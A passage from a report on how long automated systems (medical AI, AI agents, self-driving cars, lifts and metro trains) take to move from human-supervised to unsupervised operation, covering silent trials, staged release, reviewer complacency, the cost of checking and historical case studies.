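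On past images held back from its training, the model scored 0.90 on a standard measure, meaning that it ranked a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one 90% of the time. On the 523 kidneys in the silent trial it scored 0.50, no better than chance, and it labelled every kidney as obstructed. The main cause was the image file format. The model had been trained on JPEG files, but the new images were PNG files, and saving them as JPEGs raised the score to 0.85. The new patients were also younger, but adjusting for age barely helped. The team then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, in which it scored 0.91.

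More tests on the old images would not have revealed the fault, and the fault harmed no patients because the trial was silent. An NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software began the same way, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*.

Silent trials have limits. The trial in Toronto measured agreement with surgeons' decisions, so it could not show whether the model was right when it disagreed with them. *AI as an intervention* recommends adding off-policy evaluation, which estimates from past records how patients would have fared under the model's decisions. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found inconsistent terms and reporting across silent trials in healthcare, and no formal guidance for them.

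The method suits tasks made up of separate judgements, such as reading scans. It is weaker for driving, because each steering decision affects what happens next, and a silent system's decisions are never carried out. If the system would have moved left but the human stayed in the lane, the recording from then on shows only the results of the human's choice.

### Replay in simulation and staged release

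Replay partly solves that problem by letting the software act on recorded situations. Waymo (2020) describes running its software through large collections of driving logs, and the company adds each takeover to a library of test scenarios. Engineers can then test a new version on years of recorded problems without putting it on the road.

A replay test is fair only if the developers have not already used the recordings to improve the software, and usually they have. For this reason, Schwall and colleagues did not test Waymo's newest version on the 2019 takeovers. Waymo had already used lessons from those events to improve it, so a good result could have been misleading.

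Staged release gathers evidence from real operation while limiting the harm if the system performs worse than expected. In each new place, Waymo starts with people driving, then lets the software drive with an operator on board, and removes the operator only after a separate decision. Each decision covers one software configuration, one vehicle type and one operating domain.

If a driverless car were ten times as deadly as human drivers, a small fleet would have about a 10% chance of killing someone in its first million miles. A fleet that began with 100 million miles would be expected to kill about 11 people. If the first million miles go well, they justify slightly more confidence and a somewhat larger fleet. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version of this idea, called "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation so far sets a cautious lower bound on the chance of getting through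 the next period without a failure.

Removing the human can also mean adding parts that the supervised system never needed. In October 2025, the self-driving truck company Waabi ran trucks with nobody on board at a closed track. Until then, people on board had watched for faults and stopped the truck if necessary. According to Waabi's *From closed course to public roads* (2025), before removing them the company had to add backup power, computing, steering and braking, along with software that monitors the truck and responds to faults. The supervised trucks' driving record does not show that these new parts work.

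### Rules that promote a system after enough good work

For office tasks, a company could set a rule in advance for when an AI agent may stop submitting its work for approval. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose such a rule. It treats each skill separately and moves the agent from watching, to drafting, to acting with approval, to acting alone. The test for promotion has four steps:

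1. Take the latest *N* outputs and find the share that a person had to correct.
2. Check that this share is below a set limit and lower than it was three batches earlier.
3. If the company has a reliable automatic quality score, check that enough of the outputs pass it.
4. Get a person's explicit approval.

An agent is demoted automatically if corrections rise above a second limit or if the cases become too unfamiliar. The second step is flawed as written, because an agent that never needs correction can't improve on its earlier batches and so would never qualify.

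The proposal does not set *N*, but the rule of three shows what a given choice would prove. If a reviewer corrects none of 300 outputs, the correction rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The error rate may be higher because, as Weber and Taneja warn, few corrections may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. If the reviewer catches only half of the errors, the same 300 outputs show an error rate below 2%. To measure the reviewer's catch rate, Weber and Taneja recommend occasional seeded checks, which could mean adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewer finds.

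Repeated testing gives an unreliable agent more chances to pass by luck. An agent that makes errors in 1% of cases has only a 5% chance of completing a batch of 300 without one, but over 20 batches its chance of at least one clean batch is 63%. A company that promotes agents after their first clean batch will therefore promote many that were merely lucky. It can reduce this risk by fixing the number of attempts in advance or by requiring a longer clean run after each failed attempt.

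Weber and Taneja's pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, and a language model graded the answers. The pilot did not test the promotion rule.

### When an update or a new setting resets the count

All of these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Jang, writing about insurance, argues that each software release is an abrupt change in the risk. Waymo drove the 116 million miles in Jang's dataset in four metropolitan areas with a series of software versions, so any one version has far fewer miles in any one area. Scanlon and colleagues concede that a version may never accumulate enough miles for a proper statistical test. It is also unclear how large a change has to be to count as a new version.

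Counting only the miles driven by the current software version leaves too little data, while counting every mile includes those driven by software that no longer exists. Scanlon and colleagues discuss compromises, such as using only the most recent miles or giving them more weight.

Evidence from old conditions can still count if there is good reason to think that the new conditions are no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car with unchanged software that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, then under the paper's conservative method 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure can replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is as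 safe.

Stricter targets can leave even less room for reusing evidence from earlier testing. In a case from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a car has driven 69 million miles without a death in one city, and the assessor is 80% confident that a second city is safer. Significantly more testing would still be needed in the second city to show that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers there.

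Improving a system can therefore make it harder to prove safe, because each fix may lower the failure rate but also makes the earlier evidence less relevant. The Digital Apprentice has a severe version of this problem. It uses people's corrections to adjust the agent within hours, so a single batch of outputs may come from several slightly different agents. A large online service can repeat its test within days of each update if it can check the results that quickly, but a fleet of 100 cars would have to keep the same software for more than 12 years to finish the equivalent test once.

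## What the human backup does, and how it fails

While developers gather that evidence, the human backup has to catch the system's mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, people get worse at catching them and each catch costs more, so supervision that suits a poor system can be unreliable and expensive for a good one.

### Why people miss rare failures

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the automatic controls and takes over when they fail. The paper argues that automation makes both tasks harder.

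Experiments have shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks.

Taking over is hard because unused skills fade. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may handle the controls like a beginner, and operators usually have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. In manually run plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but in an emergency they have no time to do this. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because people rarely have to step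 in. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields where technology plays a critical role and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the same problems remained.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review of experiments, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that people monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. People who use an imperfect decision aid also overlook problems it misses and follow its advice when it is wrong. Training and instructions don't prevent these errors, and teams make them too.

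People are worse at catching automation's failures when it is more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Checking reliable automation less often may be a sensible use of attention. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models of monitoring in which how often people check something depends on what they expect to gain and how much effort it takes. People therefore have little reason to check a system that almost never fails.

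A better system can therefore produce worse results. In the earlier example, the system makes errors in 1% of cases and the reviewer catches nine in ten, so 0.1% of cases reach customers with an error. If the developers halve the system's error rate but the reviewer relaxes and catches only half the errors, that share rises to 0.25%. These figures are invented, and nobody has a general formula for how fast the catch rate falls.

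### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. This account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

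The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was relying on the operator, and had designed the software to wait one second before responding, to avoid reacting to false alarms, and then to brake hard only if that would prevent the crash altogether.

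The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, looked up with about 1 second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman. An attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, which the investigators thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or soften it.

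Inexperience doesn't explain this. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Uber's test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times.

Uber had also weakened the backup. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators per car from two to one. The cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, even though the company had caught 18 operators breaking its rule on phone use in less than a year. Uber also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations.

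One crash can't show that reliable automation causes inattention, and streaming a show is a much more serious lapse than letting one's mind wander. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but called it a typical effect of complacency and criticised Uber for having no effective countermeasures. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two operators in each car and installed a camera system that alerts the driver and sends a report to a supervisor if the driver looks away for several seconds.

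### When checking stops paying

Michel Baudin's blog (2017) explains a test for factory inspection that the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. Inspecting every part pays only if the share of defective parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one.

This version assumes that inspectors find every defect. For a checker who misses some, checking pays when

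*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*

where *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the share of errors that the checker catches, *L* is the cost of an error that gets through, and *k* is the cost of checking one case. The table gives the value of the errors caught per case, if an error costs $1,000.

| System's error rate | Checker catches 90% | Checker catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90.00 | $50.00 |
| 1% | $9.00 | $5.00 |
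| 0.1% | $0.90 | $0.50 |
| 0.01% | $0.09 | $0.05 |

A $2 check is well worth its cost at a 10% error rate but wastes money at 0.1%. The checker in the middle column stays equally alert throughout, but the value of checking still falls tenfold each time the error rate does. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 0.22% for this checker, and at 0.4% for one who catches only half of the errors.

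The break-even point depends on the cost of an error. If an error costs $1 million instead of $1,000, the system needs three more nines, or another 5 to 7.5 years at Karpathy's pace, before the alert checker stops being worth $2 a case. An error can also cost a company much more than the direct damage. After the Tempe crash, Uber closed its operation there and didn't test again for about nine months.

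Reviewers can introduce errors too. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors but spoils 0.2% of correct outputs. Once the system's error rate falls below about 0.22%, the reviewer adds more errors than they remove. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

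The cost test works only if the error rate is known and steady. A company that stops reviewing every case should still check a sample, or it won't notice if an update makes the system worse. The seeded checks that Weber and Taneja recommend also give reviewers a reason to stay alert, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate. Telling reviewers that some of the errors are planted might avoid this.

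### Selective autonomy

A company doesn't have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. It can also use selective autonomy. If the system handles a share *c* of cases alone with error rate *e*, and people handle the rest with error rate *h*, the total error rate is

*c* × *e* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Suppose the system handles 80% of cases with an error rate of 0.1%, and people handle the other 20% with an error rate of 2%. The overall error rate is 0.08% + 0.40%, or 0.48%. People make five-sixths of the errors, so even if the system made none on its 80% of cases, the overall rate would only fall to 0.40%.

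The human error rate may rise above 2%, because people now handle only the difficult cases. Bainbridge observed that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. If people get 5% of the difficult cases wrong, the total error rate rises to 1.08%.

The formula also depends on a good confidence signal, a score that separates the cases the system will get right from those it will get wrong. Suppose the system would make 40 errors if it handled all 1,000 cases alone. To have an error rate of 0.1% on the 800 cases it keeps, it must pass on about 39 of the 40 cases it would get wrong. If it chose the 800 at random, its error rate on them would be 4%, and the total error rate would be 3.6%.

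### How good the confidence signal is

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested selective autonomy with 16 AI agent systems on 750 medical audit cases. In a typical case, the agent searches a patient's records to decide whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It then gives a verdict and a percentage for its confidence. A rule accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to human review.

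The researchers used half of the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. A system passed if there was 95% confidence that at least 76% of final verdicts were correct, with people and agent combined.

The systems' stated confidence was a weak signal of whether their verdicts were correct. The researchers scored how well it ranked correct verdicts above wrong ones, using the same scale as the Toronto kidney trial, where 0.5 is chance. The 16 systems scored between 0.56 and 0.71. Even on the half of cases where they were most confident, the systems got between 16% and 26% wrong.

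| System | Correct without review | Confidence signal | Cases sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 0.65 | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 0.68 | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.68 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.60 | 39.2% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 65.9% | 0.66 | 67.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 0.56 | 100% |

More accurate systems didn't have better signals for deciding which cases to send to people. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human review to meet the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence levels, and the only usable threshold sent every case to people. One of the sixteen systems, GLM-5.2, failed. It sent only 10.9% of cases to people and got 76.2% right overall, which was too close to the target to pass with 95% confidence.

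Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers get 90% of the cases they receive right, however difficult the cases are, and didn't measure their actual accuracy. On that assumption, Opus 5 and its reviewers together get about 16% of cases wrong. Opus 5 handles 78% of the cases itself and gets about 18% of those wrong, compared with the 0.1% in the worked example.

The assumption also explains the study's most discouraging result, that a target of 85% requires people to review more than 90% of cases for every system. The researchers set each threshold with a safety margin of five percentage points, so a target of 85% meant aiming for 90%, the most that the assumed reviewers could achieve. Better reviewers could meet the same target by reviewing fewer cases.

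### How many machines one person can help

With on-call help, the amount of human work depends on how often machines ask and how long each answer takes:

machines per person = 60 ÷ (requests per machine-hour × minutes per request)

Suppose each machine asks for help once every two hours and each request takes 3 minutes. Each machine then needs 1.5 minutes of help per hour, so one person can cover 40 machines. The same calculation applies to robotaxi agents and to the "crew chiefs" who help warehouse robots remotely. Waymo has one agent for about 43 cars, so if every car is running, each can get at most 1.4 minutes of help per hour.

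Most of the labour saving comes early. Going from one person per machine to one per ten machines cuts labour by 90%, while going from one per ten to one per hundred saves only another 9% of the original amount. A company therefore has little financial reason to eliminate its last on-call staff.

The formula gives an upper limit, because working at that limit would keep the helper busy every minute, with no slack for requests that arrive together. If one person receives 16 requests an hour at random times, and each takes 3 minutes on average, that person is busy 80% of the time. The average wait is still 12 minutes, according to the standard queueing formula. If the requests come from just 32 machines, the wait is about 6 minutes, because a waiting machine doesn't send new requests.

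If ten people share one queue of 160 requests an hour, they are just as busy as they would be with separate queues, but the average wait falls to about 37 seconds. A large fleet can therefore keep its helpers busier than a small one can.

Sharing staff among machines doesn't help much when many machines need help for the same reason, such as a network failure or a power cut that knocks out traffic lights. Suppose ten people cover 280 machines and are normally busy 70% of the time. If 70 machines need help at once, they create 210 minutes of extra work while the other machines keep sending their usual requests. The backlog takes nearly an hour to clear. A company can either pay for spare staff who are idle most days or build machines that can wait safely for help.

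Whether a system can safely wait for a human depends on the task. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, but an aircraft in flight has to be kept stable. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. Bainbridge advised against building a system if engineers can't provide that response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

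## Lifts and driverless trains: gaps that have closed

Operators stayed in busy office lifts for about 25 years after the machinery could select stops automatically, and London's Victoria line still has a driver on every train 58 years after automatic driving began there. Lifts and metro trains should have been easy to automate, because they run on fixed paths that walls can keep clear and can usually stop and wait for help.

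### Lifts in quiet and busy buildings

Lifts that passengers could work alone appeared in the 1890s. *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, by the architectural historian Lee Gray in Elevator World, traces their development. Passengers opened and closed the doors themselves and pressed a button for their floor. The car answered one call at a time and stopped level with the floor only if it travelled slowly. These lifts suited private houses and small apartment buildings, where they ran without an operator from the start, so the gap there was about zero.

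Busy office buildings needed several fast cars, each picking up many passengers per trip. In 1925, engineers at the lift maker Otis applied for patents on three designs. In the first, an operator pressed the floor buttons, closed the doors and started the car, while the machinery determined the stops. The second had no operator, and the third, for department stores, stopped at every floor while the operator announced the merchandise. The first also gave the operator emergency and override switches, which Gray takes as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator from large buildings.

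The version without an operator mostly went into quieter buildings, and its passengers still worked the doors by hand. Powered doors existed, but Gray suggests that they may not have been safe enough without an operator. According to *Woolworth Building Elevators*, doors accounted for 85% of accidents in public lifts in the early days of that New York skyscraper, which opened in 1913. Some buildings compromised with "dual control", in which an operator ran the lift during the morning, noon and evening rush and passengers used the buttons the rest of the time.

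Office buildings began running lifts without operators around 1950. A chronology by Stephen Nichols, an Otis engineer, quoted in The Health Care Blog, dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift to 1950, in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. Apartment buildings had had operatorless lifts for decades, so "first" presumably means the first of the modern kind.

Heavy traffic was the other obstacle. In 1950 Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor, still considered operatorless lifts impractical in busy offices, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*. He patented a system in which operators at a console would watch the cars on closed-circuit television, ask passengers for their floors and press the buttons remotely. Otis developed an automatic controller that favoured upward trips in the morning and downward trips at closing time.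 According to Time's *Goods & Services*, the company said its installation in Evanston, Illinois, was the first to make self-service practical in busy office buildings.

Nichols dates lifts that chose their own stops to 1924, and Otis was advertising them by 1926. From those dates to 1950, the gap for busy offices was 24 to 26 years.

It is harder to say when most lifts became unsupervised. The U.S. Census Bureau recorded 87,000 lift operators in 1940, 97,000 in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. If the decline in the 1960s was steady, the number fell below half its 1950 level in about 1967. Most lifts were probably unsupervised before then, because new buildings kept adding lifts that never had an operator.

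### What ended the delay for lifts

A popular explanation is the New York strike of September 1945. In *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a broadcast for the US radio network NPR, Henn (2015) said that building owners demanded a change after the strike and that the industry then tried to win over the public.

The strike by 15,000 lift operators, doormen, porters and other building workers kept more than 1.5 million people from their jobs for a week, according to Freeman's *Working Class New York*. An arbitrator then set terms that favoured the strikers. Freeman reports an estimated $100 million loss to the economy, which Henn's broadcast described as lost taxes instead.

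The evidence that the 1945 strike caused automation is weak. More than 10,000 New York lift operators had struck for a fortnight in 1936, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *New York Strike Ends* (1936), and automated lifts were still rare nine years later. The 1945 strike ended with a ten-year peace agreement, according to *Our History* by the union 32BJ SEIU, so owners had some protection from another strike when the new lifts arrived. The 1945 strike may have made owners keener to automate, but they could not buy a lift that coped with office crowds until about five years later.

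Saving on wages gave owners a strong reason to automate throughout the gap. Gray quotes a 1927 estimate that two lifts running around the clock needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year in total. Otis charged only 2.5% more for its Evanston system than for operator-run lifts. On a hypothetical $100,000 installation, saving the 1927 wages would recover the extra $2,500 in under eight months. Wages can therefore explain why owners removed operators quickly once the technology worked, but not why they waited until 1950.

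Public distrust caused some delay. In 1954 the New Yorker reported that most lifts being installed in big new buildings were automatic, but that operators would run them until owners believed tenants were brave enough to press the buttons. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes the report and describes the recorded voices that two manufacturers introduced to reassure passengers. Westinghouse's "Phantom Voice" told passengers to press a button for their floor and, if the car stopped unexpectedly, explained what had happened.

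Henn's broadcast attributed the whole half-century of delay after about 1900 to distrust, but people had ridden alone in apartment lifts for most of that time. The 1954 report supports the claim that distrust caused a delay of a few years, in buildings that already had the equipment. The better-supported causes of the long wait are doors that were unsafe without an operator and controls that could not manage a crowd.

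### The grades of train automation

The railway industry has its own scale of five grades of automation (GoA), based on who does each of four jobs: driving, watching the track, supervising passengers as they board and leave, and dealing with disruption. *Digital Train Control* (Erskine and Milburn, 2019) sets out the grades.

| Grade | What the equipment does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | No automatic protection | A driver runs the train by sight |
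| GoA1 | Enforces limits on speed and movement | A driver does everything else |
| GoA2 | Drives between stations | A driver in the cab watches the track, supervises boarding and handles faults |
| GoA3 | Drives and watches the track | An attendant on board supervises boarding and handles faults |
| GoA4 | Drives, watches the track and supervises boarding | Staff in a control centre or near the line handle disruption |

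GoA2 is supervised operation with live monitoring. The office lift of the late 1920s was similar, because the machinery determined the stops while an operator handled the doors and started the car. GoA4 counts as unsupervised because nobody watches each train ready to take over the driving. Controllers still oversee traffic on the whole line, as they do when trains have drivers.

In 2019, most automated metro lines were GoA2, though the trend was towards GoA4. GoA3 was rare, probably in part because each train still needs a member of staff, so it saves little labour.

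### What closed tracks and platform doors change

When a train drives itself, the driver still has to watch for people on the track. In a tunnel or on a viaduct, barriers keep most people and vehicles away. Platform doors, which open only when a train is in the station, close off the platform edge, where people could still reach the track. They also take over some of the supervision of boarding.

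These barriers reduce how reliable the train's own detection has to be. If people or objects get in front of trains at a rate *r* per station stop, and the train fails to avoid them with probability *m*, the collision rate is *r* × *m*. To keep it below a target *T*, the railway needs

*m* ≤ *T* ÷ *r*

If something gets in the way once in 100,000 stops, and the railway accepts one collision in 100 million stops, the train can miss at most one obstacle in 1,000. If platform doors prevent 99% of these intrusions, the train can miss one in ten of the rest. Its detection then needs two fewer nines of reliability, which would take 3.3 to 5 years to gain at the pace Karpathy described for self-driving cars. If the doors prevent 99.9%, the railway meets its target even if the train detects nothing.

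These figures are invented. Platform doors also bring a new danger, because they can trap someone, but they are simple machines that repeat the same movement thousands of times a day. A line with 25 stations and 400 trains a day in each direction makes 20,000 station stops daily. By the rule of three, 150 days without a failure would show that doors fail at fewer than one stop in a million.

Open railways are much harder to automate. Erskine and Milburn list trespassers, animals, floods, fires and level crossings among the things a driver must deal with, and Britain's manual for train drivers is 948 pages long. In 2019, few open railways had automated much beyond enforcing speed and movement limits.

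### Lines built without drivers and lines converted later

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with automatic driving. The operator in the cab closes the doors, presses buttons to start the train and takes over if something goes wrong. The line has no platform doors, and its trains still have a human backup after 58 years.

Lille, in northern France, opened a metro line in 1983 with no staff on its trains. Its designers planned for this from the start, with a closed track and platform doors at every station. The line never ran a supervised passenger service, so its gap is zero. The gap for metro trains in general would be 15 years if measured from the Victoria line's opening to Lille's, but the two lines have different operating domains.

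Paris has used both approaches. Its transport operator, RATP, began testing automatic driving in 1951 (Stablo and Leroy, 1972, *Recent Automatic Driving Applications, in the Paris Underground*). *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* (Churchill, 2012) dates the network's automatic driving and control centre to between 1955 and 1990. Drivers stayed in the cabs. In 1998 RATP opened line 14, which was fully automatic from the start (Jampala, 2011, *Paris Metro sets the pace*).

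Paris Metro Line 1, which opened in 1900, got its first driverless trains in November 2011. If it had automatic driving by 1990, the gap between automatic driving and driverless trains was at least 21 years. All the technical elements had already been tested on Line 14, according to Rail Engineer's *Paris Metro Line 1 a new beginning*, so the technology was in daily use elsewhere in Paris for the last 13 of those years.

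Seven of the 13 years passed before the regional transport authority approved the project in 2005. The other six were spent mostly on planning and engineering. According to slides by RATP (2012), the work could not interrupt traffic and was limited to three hours a night, on a line that also needed its usual maintenance. The new system had to be "better than the train driver in all fields", so engineers first had to analyse every safety task that drivers performed. Up to 100 engineers worked on fitting the parts together.

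The new control centre opened in May 2010. UITP's *Full automation of line 1 of the Paris Métro, a service project* (2010) forecast that the first automatic train would carry passengers in June 2011, but this happened about five months later. RATP then ran trains with and without drivers on the same line and planned to finish the changeover in December 2012, according to TransportXtra's *London set to bite bullet on driverless tubes* (2011).

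| Operating domain | First supervised use in real work | First unsupervised public service | Gap | Human help that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts in small buildings | None | 1890s | About zero | Repairs and rescue |
| Lifts in busy US offices | 1924–26 | 1950 | 24–26 years | Alarm or phone in the car |
| Lille metro | None | 1983 | Zero | Control centre and mobile staff |
| Paris line 1 | By 1990 | 2011 | At least 21 years | Control centre and teams along the line |
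| Victoria line | 1968 | Open | More than 58 years | Driver in the cab |

The figure for line 1 needs a caveat because RATP added platform doors during the conversion. The gap never closed on the original line, where drivers supervised automatic trains without platform doors. Similarly, the Dallas lift had automatic doors, which the lifts of 1926 lacked when no operator was present. In both cases, engineers changed the surroundings or the doors to remove part of the operator's job, so they did not need a machine that could do everything a person did.

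Builders can include these changes in the design of a new line. On an old line, the operator has to pay for them separately and install them while the line is in service, and it already has trained drivers to run the trains. The technology can therefore be ready long before removing the drivers is worth the cost and trouble.

### Whether unions or public fear explain the delay

New lines such as Lille and line 14 also have no existing drivers to displace, so their quick start could reflect either better engineering or a lack of union resistance.

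Line 1 helps to separate the two. It had about 250 drivers, and RATP began talks with their unions in 2007, four years before the first driverless train. Accounts differ on how difficult the talks were; Rail Engineer calls them constructive. Drivers could move to another line or retrain for more senior jobs in the control centre or stations, and older ones could stay until the changeover and then retire. RATP also created mobile teams, based every four or five stations. The unions may have affected the cost and the timetable, but they did not prevent the conversion. This doesn't show that unions never matter, since RATP had other work to offer and a new line it could use as an example.

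The Victoria line is a less useful test because either of two obstacles could be enough to keep a driver in the cab. London's rail unions oppose driverless trains, and the line has no platform doors.

A strong union did not preserve lift operators' jobs. A newspaper report reposted by Real Time 1960s (1963) quotes the union's president, who said New York had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, a fall of 71%. The same report describes women who refused to board an empty car until other passengers joined them. They seem to have feared crime, not the machinery, and their fear didn't stop owners from removing the operators.

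Public fear can lengthen a gap by raising the standard a system must meet. Erskine and Milburn cite research on self-driving cars suggesting that society may accept autonomous systems only if they are about 100 times better than the average driver. That would require two more nines of reliability than matching the driver. RATP set itself the lower target of beating the train driver in every field.

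Freight trains can keep their drivers for a long time even though they have no passengers to reassure. In its AutoHaul project, the mining company Rio Tinto runs unattended iron-ore trains on open track in remote Western Australia. It had a strong reason to remove the drivers, because stopping three times to change them added more than an hour to a typical journey. It still had to satisfy Australia's rail safety regulator that the trains could run safely with nobody on board. Erskine and Milburn consider AutoHaul perhaps the most important step towards automating open railways, but say it did not solve every problem of watching an open track.

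## Driving: from safety drivers to driverless service

Ordinary roads have no platform doors to keep people out of the way, so a self-driving car has to detect and avoid everyone itself. Waymo opened a driverless service in Phoenix, Arizona, three and a half years after its first passenger trials there, and it now completes the last stages of introducing the service in a new city within months. Tesla owners still have to watch the road while their car drives.

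### Waymo's first city

Google started the project that became Waymo in January 2009. According to Waymo's timeline, the first goal was to drive ten 100-mile routes without interruption in Toyota Priuses. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, took a driverless ride on public roads in Austin, Texas, in a small car with no steering wheel or pedals. This was the first unsupervised ride, but it was a single trip, and public service did not begin until five years later.

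In April 2017 Waymo began offering rides to invited residents of the Phoenix area, with a safety driver in each car. That November it started testing there with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Robohub's *Waymo deploys with no human safety driver oversight* (2017), the company's last published record at the time was 83,000 miles between "required interventions". These were takeovers where a simulation later showed that the car would have done the wrong thing.

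Waymo had driven only 3.5 million test miles by then. Robohub put the human rate at one injury crash per 1.2 million miles, so human drivers would have had about three injury crashes over that distance, too few for a useful comparison. Waymo therefore started small and took almost three more years to open the driverless service to everyone, in October 2020.

The gap is nearly 12 years measured from the start of the project and 3.5 years measured from the start of the passenger trials. The 3.5-year figure fits this report's main measure, because for most of the first eight years the cars carried no passengers who needed a ride. It may be slightly too short, because the people still monitoring the vans in 2021 may have been responsible for intervening immediately.

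### How the wait shrank in later cities

Waymo's announcements show much the same sequence in each new city:

1. People drive the cars to map the streets.
2. The software drives with a specialist at the wheel.
3. The specialist leaves, and employees ride without a driver.
4. Waymo invites members of the public from a waiting list.
5. Anyone with the app can order a ride.

Operators add airports and freeways to a driverless service separately, after testing each. In August 2026, Waymo was already carrying public passengers in Dallas without drivers, but it had not begun driverless tests on the city's freeways.

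The table shows how long Waymo took to get from the third step to the fifth.

| City | Public rides with a safety driver | Driver first removed | Driverless rides open to anyone | Time from removal to open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | April 2017 | November 2017 | October 2020 | 35 months |
| San Francisco | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | About 2 years |
| Los Angeles | None reported | 2023 | 2024 | About 1 year |
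| Dallas | None reported | By February 2026 | August 2026 | At least 5 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | None reported | July 2026 or soon after | October 2026 | About 3 months |

On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced that it would soon remove the drivers from its cars in San Diego, Tampa, Denver and Las Vegas. It began carrying public riders in San Diego, Tampa and Denver on 1 September (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). Six weeks later, it opened the service to anyone in San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

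In San Francisco, Waymo's selected testers began riding with safety drivers in 2021, and people from its waiting list began riding without a safety driver in 2022. The gap between supervised and driverless service is about one year if the waiting-list riders count as ordinary customers, and about three years if it ends when anyone could order a ride.

In the later cities, Waymo never carried public riders with a safety driver, so the main measure gives a gap of zero, as it does for the Lille metro. But specialists still supervised the software in tests. Waymo announced its move into Tampa in November 2025, so the whole sequence there took less than 11 months.

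These short waits show that a working system can move quickly to a similar place, which is much easier than making it work the first time. Robohub noted in 2017 that Phoenix had wide streets on a regular grid, little rain and few pedestrians, and warned that success there would not mean a car could drive in Boston the next day. Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone about four years after its Phoenix service. By the time it reached Tampa, its cars had already driven in both cities.

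Specialists return when the vehicle model changes, even in a familiar city. In July 2026 Waymo was testing its current software in the Hyundai Ioniq 5 with specialists on board, while its other models carried passengers without them.

### How often the cars need help

Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often remote staff help their cars, and none would say, but California's utilities regulator now publishes some of this information for Waymo.

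Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analysed the California regulator's data for July to September 2026. Waymo gave 4.08 million driverless rides in the state that quarter. September was a record month, with about 357,000 rides a week. Waymo's remote staff dealt with 161,824 "remote assistance stops", about one for every 200 miles driven.

At most 4% of rides included such a stop. The true share is probably nearer 2%, because the cars drove 48% of their miles without a rider and stops seem to depend on miles driven. If only these stops count as help, coverage (the share of rides without help) is 96% to 98%.

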